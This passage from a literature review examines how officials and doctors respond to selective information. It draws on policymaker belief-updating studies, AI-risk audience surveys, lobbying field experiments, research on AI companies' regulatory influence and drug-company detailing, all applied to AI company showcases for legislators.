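Most participants so far were volunteers in university laboratories or on survey websites. In *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, Vivalt and Coville (2023) studied people closer to government. They surveyed 400 people at or through the World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank, mostly at workshops on evaluating aid programmes and at the banks' headquarters. About 21% were policymakers, meaning programme officers, evaluation specialists and mid-level ministry staff. Another 40% were practitioners, such as staff of the banks and aid agencies, and 39% were researchers. Vivalt and Coville did not target senior officials, but they note that such officials often rely on briefings from people like these.

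Participants estimated how much cash transfers and school meals would raise school enrolment. They assigned probabilities to a range of possible effects, which showed how certain they were as well as what they expected. Policymakers expected larger effects than researchers did and were more certain, although they reported knowing less about the programmes. As a group, policymakers made predictions for cash transfers that resembled the spread of results in real studies, so their optimism was not clearly wrong, but individual policymakers were probably overconfident.

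Participants then saw hypothetical study results, which the researchers had randomly set to be better or worse than each person expected. Good news roughly doubled the odds that someone moved more than halfway towards the new evidence. On a scale where 0 means keeping the old estimate and 1 means adopting the new one, good news raised the average response by about 0.17. That figure excludes extreme answers. When the researchers excluded more answers, the effect was less than half as large and not statistically significant.

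The evidence that participants paid too little attention to uncertainty is weaker. Vivalt and Coville varied the width of the confidence intervals, which show how precise a result is, and compared participants' responses with those of someone following Bayes' rule. Participants seemed to respond too little to the width, but the difference was statistically significant in only one of three analyses. The researchers estimate that, after six typical studies, both biases together would lead someone to expect an effect of 4.5 percentage points instead of 4.1. The range of effects that person considered plausible would be 31% too narrow. The 0.4-point error is modest, but the excess confidence seems more worrying because an overconfident official has less reason to look for further evidence.

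Participants did give some weight to uncertainty. In another part of the study, 308 people divided funds among cash transfers, school meals and further research, knowing that the researchers would carry out one randomly chosen person's decision. People gave cash transfers 7.1 percentage points more of the money if they saw cash-transfer results that were one percentage point higher, and 8.4 points less if they saw wide confidence intervals.

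Vivalt and Coville found no significant differences in these biases between policymakers, practitioners and researchers, though with only about 84 policymakers in the sample, they could easily have missed a moderate difference. The study does not support the idea that officials are unusually gullible. It suggests that they may start with firmer expectations and then make much the same mistakes as the other two groups.

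The study did not test selection neglect, because the researchers set the results at random rather than choosing them to persuade. If people respond more to good news, however, a presenter who shows only good results benefits from that as well as from selection neglect. But officials at an AI briefing may disagree about which results are good news, so the finding does not predict how a demonstration of danger will change their beliefs.

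In a follow-up with 877 online workers, people judged the value of precise information somewhat better when they saw sample sizes than when they saw equivalent confidence intervals. Officials may therefore learn more from hearing that a demonstration was run 300 times than from seeing a margin of error.

### Experiments and surveys on AI risk

An online experiment tested whether the form of a story changes people's concern about AI. Each of the 1,794 participants, from the United States, Britain and Australia, read a short account of an AI harm, such as biased facial recognition, deepfakes or the design of chemical weapons. Each account came in two versions, one about a single victim and one with statistics on the scale of the problem. Both versions raised concern, but the single-victim version raised it more, apparently because readers found it more vivid.

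The most compelling account described a victim of a nerve agent designed by AI. It was also the only one set in a hypothetical future, while the others drew on news reports, so it contained no evidence that the harm had ever happened. People can reasonably become more concerned about a danger when they realise how bad it would be, even if they don't think it any more likely. A rise in concern after a danger demonstration is therefore a poor measure of what the audience has learned about the probability of harm.

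In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) asked an audience at Harvard to estimate the probability that AI would cause human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment, assuming that companies could develop it largely unimpeded. Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that advanced AI threatens human extinction. The audience gave estimates before and after a March 2026 event where Soares gave a 13-minute talk on the book, discussed it with Kestin for about 35 minutes and took questions. Kestin raised counterarguments along the way.

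Among the 89 people whose answers the researchers could match, the mean estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Most gave the same answer both times, while 29 raised their estimate and 6 lowered it. The change depended strongly on how much people said they had already heard about the subject.

| Earlier familiarity with the arguments | People | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate | Mean change (points) |
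|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

It would make sense for newcomers to move most, because more of what they heard was new to them. Someone who had already read the book would have had little reason to change their mind when they heard its argument again. The fall among self-described experts comes from two people, so it may well be due to chance.

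The audience was far from typical. Attendees had chosen to attend an event about a book with an alarming title, and 93% of them already agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, while 70% of American voters agreed with the same statement in a 2023 poll. Only about half of the roughly 180 attendees completed both surveys. There was no control group, and people who had just listened to Soares may have felt some pressure to give higher answers, although the survey was anonymous. The organizers asked about earlier familiarity only after the event, so people who had just changed their minds may have been more likely to call themselves newcomers. Both researchers were on stage, and one of them argued for the view whose spread they were measuring.

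Even taken at face value, the result concerns an hour of argument and discussion, and the readers in the online experiment saw only text. Neither group watched an AI system do anything. A direct test of a showcase would randomly assign officials or their staff to see a demonstration alone, to see it along with the number of failed attempts, or to see nothing. Researchers would ask for their estimates of specific risks beforehand, the same day and some weeks later, to distinguish what they learned from the demonstration from what they already believed.

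### Staff, rivals and repetition

Officials have staff, which laboratory participants lack, and staff may be their most useful extra resource. An aide who asks how many runs the company left out serves the same purpose as Enke's on-screen reminder. But aides who remember a briefing's stories better than its figures can pass that bias on, because their memo to a member who missed the briefing may consist mainly of stories. The practitioners and researchers whom Vivalt and Coville surveyed do much of this summarising, and their biases looked similar to policymakers'.

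Officials also hear from a company's rivals and critics, whereas the participants in these experiments mostly had a single source. A critic may point out what a demonstration omitted, which should help. But if the critic only adds a chosen failure to the company's chosen success, the official has two selected cases and still doesn't know how often the system fails. Hearing both stories may at least make each fade from memory sooner than it would have alone.

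Repeated exposure could make demonstrations more or less persuasive. The familiar members of the Harvard audience barely changed their views, which suggests that a legislator's first demonstration may affect them more than their tenth. Experience should also teach officials how much to discount what vendors show them, but only if they find out how the systems later performed. Enke's participants didn't improve even though they learned the correct answer after every practice round. A legislator who watches a promising pilot may wait years to learn whether the system worked elsewhere, or may never find out.

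Officials also have party positions, constituents and careers to consider, and none of these experiments asked anyone to vote on a law. A change of a few percentage points in belief could decide the vote of someone who was almost evenly divided, but would probably not change anyone else's. Measuring effects on votes takes studies of legislators at work, including field experiments that vary what information reaches their offices.

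## Lobbying research: field experiments, interviews and records

A showcase is a form of information lobbying, which means influencing officials by supplying facts and analysis rather than money or votes. It is unclear whether such lobbying changes many minds. A classic 1963 study of American trade policy reported that lobbyists mostly approached legislators who already agreed with them, which suggests that persuasion may not have been their main aim.

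*Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy* (Hall and Deardorff, 2006) treats lobbying as help for legislators who are already friendly to the lobbyist's cause. Legislators can influence a bill only by working on it, for example by drafting amendments or recruiting colleagues, and they have too little time and staff to work on everything they care about. If a lobbyist gives a friendly legislator research, political intelligence and labour, the legislator can do more for the cause without changing their mind.

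Hall and Deardorff argue that two older theories fit the facts less well than their own. The first is that interest groups buy votes with campaign contributions, but the sums seem too small. A study of farm groups implied that an extra $180 was enough to buy a vote on the 1985 farm bill. The second is that lobbyists persuade legislators with information. But legislators already hear from colleagues, party leaders, the White House and constituents, and they need only enough information to vote yes or no. The long reports that lobbyists bring are more useful to someone already working on a bill.

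If this is right, a legislator may leave an AI demonstration with the same opinion as before but better material for a speech. Members who attend may later sponsor bills that the host likes, but perhaps only because they were already the host's allies. Hall and Deardorff accept that lobbyists sometimes try to change minds, though they think the conditions for it are relatively uncommon. AI could be an exception, because it is a new subject and many legislators have yet to take a position on it.

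Money may still help people get a meeting. For *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials*, Kalla and Broockman worked with a political organization that tried to arrange meetings between 191 congressional offices and local members who had donated to campaigns. In a summary of the experiment, they report that offices gave donors a hearing more readily than ordinary constituents, even though these donors were neither rich nor well known. The experiment did not measure officials' beliefs.

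### An email experiment on AI

Schiff and Schiff (2023), in *Narratives and expert information in agenda-setting*, tested what makes legislators pay attention to AI. In late 2021, about a year before the release of ChatGPT, they and an AI think tank emailed more than 7,300 US state legislative offices. Each office received one of six versions of the email at random. The emails included an invitation to a webinar for state legislators on AI.

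Some offices got a story, some got expert information with a fact sheet, and a control group got only background on the think tank. The stories and expert information focused on either economic and international competition or ethics and social effects. In an article for general readers, Schiff and Schiff describe one story about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of a facial recognition error. Another story was about growing competition between the United States and China.

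The researchers counted an office as engaged if someone clicked a link to the story or fact sheet, or registered for or attended the webinar. Stories raised engagement by 34% over the control group (30% according to the article for general readers), and expert information raised it by 28%, so the two did about equally well. These increases are relative, so a 34% increase would, for example, take engagement from 3% of offices to about 4%.

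Ethical themes attracted as much interest as economic ones, regardless of party. Offices engaged more in states with well-resourced legislatures and in states with less experience of AI policy. The second pattern suggests that invitations to AI events may attract the most interest where officials have the least knowledge to judge what they see.

Schiff and Schiff call the stories "persuasive", but a click shows only that a subject caught someone's attention. Stories affected beliefs for longer than statistics did among the online participants who read product reviews, but this experiment can't show whether the same is true here. The sender was also a nonpartisan think tank, and a company with a product to sell might have received a different response.

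### Restaurants, offices and inboxes

Other researchers have asked legislators for something more than a click, namely public support for a policy. Their results seem to conflict.

For *Social Lobbying* (2022), Grose, Lopez and colleagues worked with a lobbying firm that randomly divided California's state legislators into three groups. The firm asked one group to meet in their offices and another to meet in a local restaurant, and left the third alone. At the meetings, the lobbyist asked the legislator or an aide to support a state policy and to say so on social media. The researchers report in Good Authority's *When lobbyists and legislators socialize, lobbyists are more likely to get what they want* that legislators lobbied in restaurants backed the policy over 25 percentage points more often than those in either of the other groups. The office meetings therefore seem to have had very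 little effect.

However, Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer (2023), in *The Limits of Lobbying*, give the effect of the same experiment as 12 points. The likeliest explanation is that some legislators turned the invitation down. The 12 points would then be the average effect on everyone the firm tried to meet, and the 25 points would be the effect on those it actually met. If an invitation has no effect on people who decline it, the two are related as follows:

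effect on those who met the lobbyist = effect of the invitation / share who accepted

An acceptance rate of 48% would account for the difference between the 12-point and 25-point figures. Good Authority describes the proportion who agreed to meet as "quite high", which suggests more than half, so something else may also contribute to the difference. The 12-point figure is more useful to a lobbying firm planning a campaign, because some of its invitations will fail, while the 25-point figure is a better guide to how a dinner affects someone who attends.

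Grose and colleagues suggest that people are more relaxed and less often interrupted in a restaurant, and that giving up time outside the office signals that a request is important. The dinners worked better on legislators who had already taken positions similar to the interest group's, and least well on those whose politics were far from the group's. This fits Hall and Deardorff's view that lobbyists mostly spur their allies to act. One of the researchers, Pamela Lopez, is a partner at K Street Consulting, so she may have a commercial interest in evidence that lobbying works.

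Camp and colleagues ran four experiments with lobbyists in two states and found no sign in any of them that lobbying increased support. In the first, in a Southern state in 2016, a citizen advocate for veterans and a staff member from the legislature's veterans' caucus briefed legislators face to face on veterans' bills. Both used the same information, and the researchers randomly chose which legislators each would brief and on which bills. Legislators cosponsored a bill 16.3% of the time without a briefing, 13.5% of the time when the advocate was assigned to brief them, and 26.7% of the time when the staff member was.

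The staffer's apparent success is overstated because, by chance, too many of the staffer's briefings were on two bills that were popular anyway. After adjusting for this, Camp and colleagues estimate that the staffer raised support by 4.0 points, with a standard error (a measure of how far chance could have moved the result) of 3.1, and that the advocate lowered it by 1.2 points, with a standard error of 2.1. They conclude that the information worked when it came from the staffer, but this experiment is weak evidence for that because chance alone could easily have produced a five-point gap between the staffer and the advocate.

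An experiment that Zelizer ran a year earlier, with the same staffer in the same legislature, makes the conclusion more plausible. Camp and colleagues report that the briefings in that experiment raised cosponsorship by about 5 percentage points, making legislators 60% more likely to support a bill.

In the other three experiments, lobbyists for higher education asked legislators in a Northern state to tweet their support for spending on colleges and students. In 2016 and 2017, a private college's lobbyist asked more than 200 legislators to support two programmes and gave each legislator a one-page research report on one of the two, chosen at random. In 2016, legislators tweeted support for 1.4% of the programmes they received a report on and 2.9% of those they did not. In 2017, the figures were 2.4% and 3.4%. In 2018, the president of a trade association emailed about half of 196 legislators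 and did not contact the rest. No one in either group tweeted support.

These experiments are precise enough to make large effects unlikely. In the first three, the lobbyist's information probably helped by no more than about 3 percentage points. But so few legislators tweeted that a small effect could have gone unnoticed. If the reports had raised tweeting by a third, as the stories raised engagement in the AI email experiment, the difference would have been only about one percentage point.

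The 2016 and 2017 experiments also tested something different from the California one. Every legislator got a request to tweet, so the researchers were testing whether adding information to the request made a difference, not whether lobbying works at all. This distinction makes the results from California and the Northern state easier to reconcile. Emails, research reports and office visits did little for lobbyists in either place, and lobbying clearly succeeded only in restaurants.

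### Staff briefings, expert findings and Brazilian mayors

The evidence that officials respond to information is stronger for sources other than lobbyists. Zelizer (2018), in *Legislating while Learning*, studied how legislators learn about bills from staff briefings, cues from colleagues, and group discussion. All three affected the positions they took. Information usually increased support, apparently by making legislators less uncertain, and it had the most influence on bills they were already inclined to support.

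Cues from colleagues determined far more of legislators' positions than earlier research had suggested, and they made briefings more effective. ControlAI noticed something similar among British parliamentarians. A demonstration could therefore influence many legislators who never saw it, if they take cues from the few who did. An experiment that only compared attendees with everyone else would miss this effect.

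Lee (2021), in *Do Policy Makers Listen to Experts?*, surveyed state and local policymakers across the United States and gave them established expert findings on three policy debates. Policymakers moved their beliefs and policy preferences towards the evidence, whether the findings were more welcome to Republicans or to Democrats. This is encouraging, but officials risk nothing by answering a survey, and an established finding deserves more trust than an example chosen by a vendor.

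The clearest evidence that a presentation can change policy comes from Brazil. For *How Research Affects Policy* (2021), Hjort, Moreira and colleagues worked with a nonpartisan confederation of municipalities that held a convention for mayors. They randomly selected some of 1,818 mayors and invited them to a 45-minute session on reminder letters to taxpayers, a simple way to collect more tax. The presenter described several randomized trials in which such letters had worked.

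Only 37.9% of the invited mayors attended. Attending raised the chance that a municipality was using the letters 15 to 24 months later by 10 percentage points; the control group's rate was 32%. As in California, this is the effect on those who attended, and the effect of being invited was smaller, at about 4 points.

In a separate experiment, Hjort and colleagues told 764 municipal officials, most of them mayors, about studies of early childhood programmes. On average, the officials were willing to give up the equivalent of about $36 in lottery tickets to learn a study's result. They changed their beliefs more after larger studies, though probably by less than they should have. About a quarter didn't change their beliefs at all. Unlike the aid officials and researchers whom Vivalt and Coville surveyed, the municipal officials didn't clearly respond more to good news.

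The session for mayors resembled a showcase in that it was short, took place at a convention, and covered a policy the organizers had picked knowing it had good evidence behind it. But the mayors heard from a source they trusted about trials that had counted failures as well as successes, and the letters were cheap and easy to adopt. Hjort and colleagues acknowledge that the session may have worked by reminding mayors about tax collection, or that a recommendation without any research might have worked as well.

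### Source, setting or the size of the request

| Experiment | Source and setting | Outcome | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schiff and Schiff | Think tank, by email | Clicks and webinar attendance | 28–34% (relative increase) |
| Grose and colleagues | Lobbyist, in a restaurant | Public support | Over 25 points (12 as quoted by Camp and colleagues) |
| Grose and colleagues | Lobbyist, in an office | Public support | Little or none |
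| Camp and colleagues, 2016 | Citizen advocate, in an office | Cosponsorship | −1.2 points |
| Camp and colleagues, 2016 | Legislative staffer, in person | Cosponsorship | 4.0 points (could be chance) |
| Camp and colleagues, 2016–2018 | Higher education lobbyists, by email | Tweets | −1.4 to 0 points |
| Hjort and colleagues | Confederation and researchers, at a convention | Adoption of a policy | 10 points for those who attended |

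The source of the information probably explains some of this pattern. Staff, established experts and the mayors' own confederation seem to have had some influence, while lobbyists who supplied similar information had no detectable influence. Officials may sensibly discount what interested parties tell them. If so, they should also discount what they see at a company's showcase. But the lobbyist in California still won support over dinner, despite being an interested party.

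Setting therefore matters, and only Grose and colleagues varied it at random while keeping the request the same. Many AI showcases are social occasions. A company that holds a reception with a live demonstration may win support partly because guests enjoyed the evening, and neither the company nor the guests could easily tell how much the system contributed. But Grose and colleagues ran one experiment in one state, and it needs repeating before anyone relies on the size of the effect.

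The size of the request does not fully explain how officials responded. Hardly any legislators in the Northern state tweeted, though a tweet takes little effort, while some Brazilian mayors changed how they collected taxes. What the official stands to gain may matter more. Tax reminder letters bring in money that a mayor can spend, whereas a tweet about college funding does little for most legislators.

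Timing could also matter. Camp and colleagues note that their lobbyists arrived when the bills were largely complete, and that lobbying may have more effect earlier, when legislators are deciding what to work on and what to put in a bill. AI companies often brief officials before there is any bill to discuss, so the failures in the Northern state may be a poor guide to what such briefings achieve.

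None of these researchers showed officials a working AI system or varied how the examples were selected. The experiments suggest that an hour-long meeting with an interested party rarely changes an opponent's mind, but they don't show how much a vivid demonstration affects someone without a settled view.

### What insiders report about AI companies

Most of the evidence on AI companies' influence comes from interviews. For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues conducted 17 interviews in January and February 2024 with experts from government, universities and civil society, mainly in the United States. They asked about regulatory capture, which they define as industry influence that leads to policies against the public interest.

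In 15 of the interviews, experts identified agenda-setting (shaping which problems and solutions officials consider) as an important channel of company influence. Thirteen mentioned advocacy, such as private meetings, panels and salon dinners. Nine mentioned information management, in which companies withhold some facts and promote others. One expert at a US think tank said companies were "selectively sharing examples of proactive, responsible use" to suggest less need for regulation. Others described companies withholding information about their training data.

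An expert in Britain described workshops and presentations where companies could shape discussion of which AI risks matter most. Such events resemble the symposia that drug companies sponsor for doctors. They could affect policy without changing anyone's estimate of a particular risk, because officials who spend time on one risk have less time for others.

Congressional staffers can also find a company's information useful while knowing that it is selective. One current or former staffer recalled a hearing to which a cryptocurrency exchange sent former senior officials who had worked on cybercrime. They mixed expertise with points that suited the company. This is harder for officials to handle than outright deception, because ignoring the witnesses would also mean losing their expertise.

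Wei and colleagues did not contact anyone who worked for a company developing general-purpose AI, so the interviews give only an outside view of what those companies intended. They also showed interviewees a list of possible channels before asking which ones mattered, which may have prompted some of the answers. The counts measure how many experts considered a channel important, not how much it changed policy. Most of the experts did not think industry had captured US AI policy, but many worried about how much influence it had.

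Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) take a more alarmed view in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, which lists 27 mechanisms of capture and counts 249 instances of them in 100 news articles. Influence over how people discuss and understand AI was one of the most frequent categories, and a claim that regulation stifles innovation was among the most common justifications. The articles concerned large international AI events, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how 'Big AI' influences AI laws and oversight*, so they probably contain more lobbying and public argument than ordinary coverage of AI policy would.

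Birhane and colleagues call capture an emergency, but they also state that their study is descriptive and does not measure how much capture occurs. A news report that an executive met a minister and argued against a rule is good evidence of an attempt at influence, but not of what the minister would have done without the meeting.

Interviews and records make it hard to tell whether lobbying changed an official's views. Zelizer points out that people with information choose when to share it and with whom, so the officials who receive it differ from those who don't. If legislators who attend company briefings are friendlier to industry, the briefings may have made them so, or companies may have invited legislators who were already friendly. Interviewees can suggest which is more likely, but they can't observe the same legislator with and without the briefing.

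### Local officials before and after ChatGPT

Surveys measure beliefs directly. For *Local US officials’ views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025), Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues put the same questions to 524 elected local officials in 2022 and 504 in 2023. OpenAI released ChatGPT between the two waves.

| Share of local officials | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Support regulating AI | 56% | 74% |
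| Republicans who support it | 43% | 68% |
| Democrats who support it | 75% | 84% |
| Expect AI's overall effect by 2100 to be negative | 35% | 55% |
| Expect it to be positive | 37% | 22% |

These changes are large compared with most of the effects in the lobbying experiments, and AI companies may not have wanted them. Officials became more pessimistic about AI in the months after the release of ChatGPT, a product that anyone could try.

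Officials may have become more worried because they tried an AI system themselves, but the survey can't isolate that effect because it had no comparison group. All the officials also lived through other companies' releases of prominent AI systems, growing media coverage and rising public concern in the same period. Hatz and colleagues say that they can't rule out other influences. It is also unclear from the survey answers how much of the change came from using AI and how much from reading about it.

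In the survey, 52% of officials felt inadequately informed to make decisions about AI, compared with 30% who felt adequately informed, which suggests that many would welcome help. Officials who feel uninformed may be more willing to attend a company's briefing and less able to notice what it leaves out. But most of those surveyed didn't expect to make decisions about AI within the next few years, so members of Congress who work on the subject may well be less impressionable.

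### Evidence in public comments

Companies also try to influence regulators in writing. When a US federal agency proposes a rule or asks for information, anyone can usually send a comment, and most agencies publish the comments they receive. In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) compared the evidence that different groups supply in these comments. They analysed 2,664 substantial comments on 40 federal proposals and requests related to AI, using language models to extract the citations. The extraction scored about 0.81 to 0.86 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

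Businesses cited less evidence than every other kind of organization. In comments of equal length, universities had 2.4 times as many citations as businesses, civil society groups 2.3 times as many, and trade associations 1.7 times as many. The difference was greatest for research articles, which universities cited about eight times as often as businesses. Businesses mostly cited websites.

Tran and colleagues considered whether companies would overwhelm regulators with technical evidence, and found little support for this in the comments. Companies could still have influence elsewhere, such as in meetings and demonstrations. A comment with few citations can also be informative. An engineer who explains how a company tests its models may tell a regulator something valuable that no published source contains, although the regulator will find it harder to check.

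Companies were not unusually likely to cite their own work. More than half of the organizations and individuals whose comments the researchers checked for self-citation did so at least once, and 38 of them, from several sectors, made 55% of the self-citations. But 64% of businesses' self-citations were to preprints, which are papers released before peer review, compared with 38.5% for universities. The business figure is based on only 117 citations, and Tran and colleagues present it as a question for further study.

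They did not measure whether any of this evidence influenced regulators, and many of the proposals have not yet led to a rule. An agency's mention of a comment is also a poor measure of success. Tran and colleagues cite Love's analysis of 854 federal rules, in which about two-thirds of the agencies' citations to comments came with no change to the binding text. Researchers can compare comments with rules because agencies publish both. A closed demonstration usually leaves no such record, so outsiders can't compare what the company showed with what officials later decided.

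## Drug-company promotion to doctors as a comparison

In medicine, outsiders can compare what a company showed its audience with what that audience later did. Drug companies send representatives to doctors' offices to promote their products, a practice called detailing, and host meals, talks and conferences. The doctors are experts who know that the visitor is selling something, and the company chooses which facts to present. Pharmacies and insurers record the doctors' later prescriptions, which researchers can count.

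Drug companies spent $57.5 billion on promotion in the US in 2004, about 24% of their revenue, according to *Information from Pharmaceutical Companies and the Quality, Quantity, and Cost* (Spurling, Mansfield and colleagues, 2010). Promotion on that scale presumably has some effect, but the figure doesn't show whether it makes doctors better informed or only increases sales.

### Two trips to a resort

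The nearest medical equivalent of a hosted AI showcase is probably a pair of symposia that Orlowski and Wateska (1992) studied in *The effects of pharmaceutical firm enticements on physician prescribing patterns*. In the late 1980s, drug companies took doctors from a large American hospital, ten at a time, on all-expenses-paid trips to vacation resorts to hear about a new drug. According to Morreim's *Prescribing under the Influence*, the doctors spent several hours a day in seminars and had the rest of the time free.

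Orlowski and Wateska followed the hospital's pharmacy records for 22 months before each symposium and 17 months after it. Average use of one drug, an intravenous antibiotic, rose from 81 units to 272, and use of the other, an intravenous heart drug, rose from 34 to 87. Both changes differed significantly from the national trend at large hospitals. Most of the doctors had believed that such a trip would not affect what they prescribed. Several conceded only that new scientific information might have influenced them indirectly.

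They may have been partly right, since a doctor who learns about a good new drug should use it more. But Morreim reports that use of the heart drug went well beyond the accepted national standard of care, and better knowledge doesn't easily explain that.

The study's only control is the national figures. Both drugs were new, so their use at this hospital might have risen anyway, for example because a department had just adopted them. The companies may also have invited doctors who were already interested. The pharmacy records covered the whole hospital, so they don't show how much of the increase came from the twenty travellers rather than their colleagues. The trips probably had some effect, but a tripling is too large to attribute to them alone.

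Spurling and colleagues found eight studies of how often doctors prescribed a sponsor's drug after a company meeting. Five reported more prescribing, and three found no significant association. One of the eight also tested whether the doctors chose appropriate treatments. After a researcher who was also a drug-company executive gave a hospital talk on Lyme disease, 75 junior doctors, 22 of whom had attended, said how they would treat several cases. The attendees were much more likely to choose the sponsor's drug for Lyme disease with a heart complication, where it was appropriate. For mild Lyme disease, which calls for ordinary oral antibiotics, none of the attendees chose an appropriate one, compared with 21% of the doctors who did not attend.

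The doctors had apparently learned what the drug was good for but not when to avoid it. The sample was small and the doctors chose whether to attend, so the result is only suggestive. Still, one would expect this result from a showcase, because the sponsor has good reason to present cases where its product works and little reason to present cases where the audience should use something else.

### Beliefs that came from the seller

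Doctors may also misjudge where their beliefs come from. Avorn, Chen and Hartley tested this in 1982 using drugs whose advertising contradicted the research, so that a doctor's belief about a drug would suggest which of the two it came from. Companies promoted drugs that widen blood vessels as a treatment for dementia, on the theory that they increased blood flow to the brain, but research had found them useless for this. Companies also promoted the painkiller propoxyphene for severe pain, although trials had found it no better than aspirin.

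In Morreim's account of the survey, 71% of the doctors believed poor blood flow was a major cause of dementia, almost a third found the blood-vessel drugs useful in older patients, and almost half thought propoxyphene was stronger than aspirin. Doctors who held the advertised beliefs often said advertisements and salespeople had little influence on them, according to *Efficacy and Cost containment in Hospital and Pharmacotherapy*.

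A single survey can't show when the doctors acquired these beliefs, and some may have picked them up from colleagues or from their own patients' apparent improvement. Most of the doctors also rejected the advertised view of both treatments. But the survey gives a good reason to distrust experts' own reports of what did or didn't persuade them. An official who says "I know it was a sales pitch" may also be a poor judge of whether it persuaded them.

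*The Accuracy of Drug Information From Pharmaceutical Sales Representatives* (Ziegler, Lew and Singer, 1995) analysed 106 statements that representatives made about drugs in 13 presentations at a university teaching hospital. It counted a statement as wrong only if it contradicted a standard reference book or the representative's own handouts. Twelve statements were wrong, and all twelve favoured the promoted drug. If errors had been equally likely to go either way, all twelve would have favoured the promoted drug only about once in 4,000 times.

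The accurate statements are just as relevant to AI showcases. The representatives made 15 statements about competitors' drugs, all true and none favourable. A listener who checked every one would have found no errors and still formed a slanted view, because the representatives had left out anything good about those drugs.

Of 27 doctors who attended and answered a survey, 7 recalled hearing a false statement, and 10 said information from representatives influenced what they prescribed. Some of the 20 who recalled no false statement may have attended presentations without errors. Still, a legislator is much less likely to catch a mistake in claims about an AI model, because the doctors were hearing about their own field and had a reference book at hand.

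### What 58 studies add up to

Spurling and colleagues searched for every study that measured both doctors' exposure to company information and their prescribing, and found 58 that were usable.

| Outcome | Unfavourable or higher | No association found | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often doctors prescribed the drug | 38 higher | 13 | None lower |
| Quality of prescribing | 5 lower | 4 | 1 mixed |
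| Cost of prescribing | 5 higher | 4 | 1 lower |

About a quarter of the results on frequency, and four in ten of those on quality and cost, showed no association. Almost all the rest point in the same direction. If promotion had no effect, we would expect some studies to find less prescribing by chance, but none did. However, journals are less likely to publish studies that find no association, so the true share of such results is probably higher than the table shows.

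In *Doctors and Drug Companies*, a commentary on Spurling and colleagues' review, Henry (2010) regrets that the review had to count studies without regard to their size or quality. Most of the studies were weak. Many surveyed doctors only once and compared those who saw more representatives with those who saw fewer, which can't show whether the visits or the prescribing habits came first. Henry concludes that the evidence of harm is not strong, but that the review did an effective job of ruling out any important benefit. Spurling and colleagues are more cautious about ruling out benefit and say that promotion may sometimes improve prescribing.

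Personal contact seems to matter. In the few studies that Spurling and colleagues could combine, visits and meetings were associated with about 2.3 times the odds of prescribing the promoted drug. For advertisements, mailings and other passive forms, the figure was 1.2, which could easily be chance. In the lobbying experiments, too, dinners succeeded where emails failed. *Mapping the Influence of Commercial Detailing on Prescribing Decisions*, a review of newer research, finds that the relationship with the representative still matters most, even though companies now also use digital channels.

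*Association between physicians' interaction with pharmaceutical companies and their clinical practices* (Brax, Fadlallah and colleagues, 2017), a later review, covered 19 studies of practising doctors. In 15 of them, contact with drug companies was consistently associated with more, worse or costlier prescribing, and the other four had mixed results. Combining six of the studies gave an odds ratio of 2.52. At that ratio, if 20% of doctors without company contact prescribed a drug, about 39% of doctors with contact would. None of the 19 studies measured patient outcomes.

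*Associations between pharmaceutical industry interactions with physicians and chronic nonmalignant pain management* reviews ten American studies with a combined total of about 1.9 million prescriber records. The studies drew on the same national databases for overlapping years, so many of those records describe the same people. The review therefore contains less evidence than ten studies of separate groups would provide.

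### Studies that deal with targeting

The biggest problem with most of this research is that companies choose which doctors to visit, just as lobbyists choose whom to brief. If representatives mostly visit doctors who already prescribe a lot, those doctors will have both more visits and more prescriptions, even if the visits don't affect prescribing.

One solution is to study what happens when someone else cuts off the visits. Between 2006 and 2012, some American teaching hospitals restricted detailing. *Association Between Academic Medical Center Pharmaceutical Detailing Policies and Physician Prescribing* (Larkin, Ang and colleagues, 2017) analysed 16 million prescriptions by 2,126 doctors at 19 of these hospitals and by more than 24,000 similar doctors who were not covered by any such policy. It compared how prescribing changed in the two groups, so a trend that affected all doctors, such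 as the arrival of a cheap generic drug, would cancel out.

Before the restrictions, drugs that companies promoted through visits each had an average of 19.3% of the prescriptions in their class. The restrictions reduced this share by 1.67 percentage points, or about 9%, relative to the comparison group. Drugs without such promotion gained 0.84 percentage points.

Prescribing changed significantly at eight of the eleven hospitals that limited gifts, limited representatives' access to the building and had a way to enforce the rules, but at only one of the eight hospitals with weaker policies. This makes it more likely that the visits were the cause. But hospitals that adopted strict rules may also have been trying harder to improve prescribing in other ways, and the study can't fully separate the two.

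Another solution is to follow the same doctor over time. American drug companies must report what they give doctors. *Nothing for Something* (Carey, Daly and Li, 2024) linked these reports to records from Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans, for 99 cancer drugs and more than 20,000 doctors. Of the payments, 97% were meals, usually during a representative's visit, and 90% were worth less than $35.

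In the year after a payment, the doctor's spending on the promoted drug rose by 4%. The increase began in the month of the payment and faded within a year. Because each doctor serves as their own comparison, a general habit of heavy prescribing can't explain the result. The sudden rise in the month of the payment makes the company's visit the more likely cause, though a company might still time its visits for when a doctor is about to use a drug more, such as just after regulators approve it for a new type of cancer.

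Carey and colleagues also checked whether patients lived longer, and found no sign that they did. Their estimate rules out a fall in one-year mortality of more than about 0.74 percentage points, compared with an overall rate of roughly 18%. After a payment, doctors also began treating patients who were already less likely to die, which by itself should have lowered the death rate. But the death rate covers all of a doctor's patients on cancer drugs, and the visit probably changed treatment for only some of them, so a benefit to that group could be hard to see in the average. Two years of follow-up would also miss any benefit that took longer to appear.

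These effects are far smaller than the tripling after the resort symposium. A free meal is a smaller gift than a resort holiday, but the difference in research methods probably also explains part of the gap. Changes of 4% to 9% are a better starting point for using medicine to estimate how much a showcase influences its audience.

### When promotion may do good

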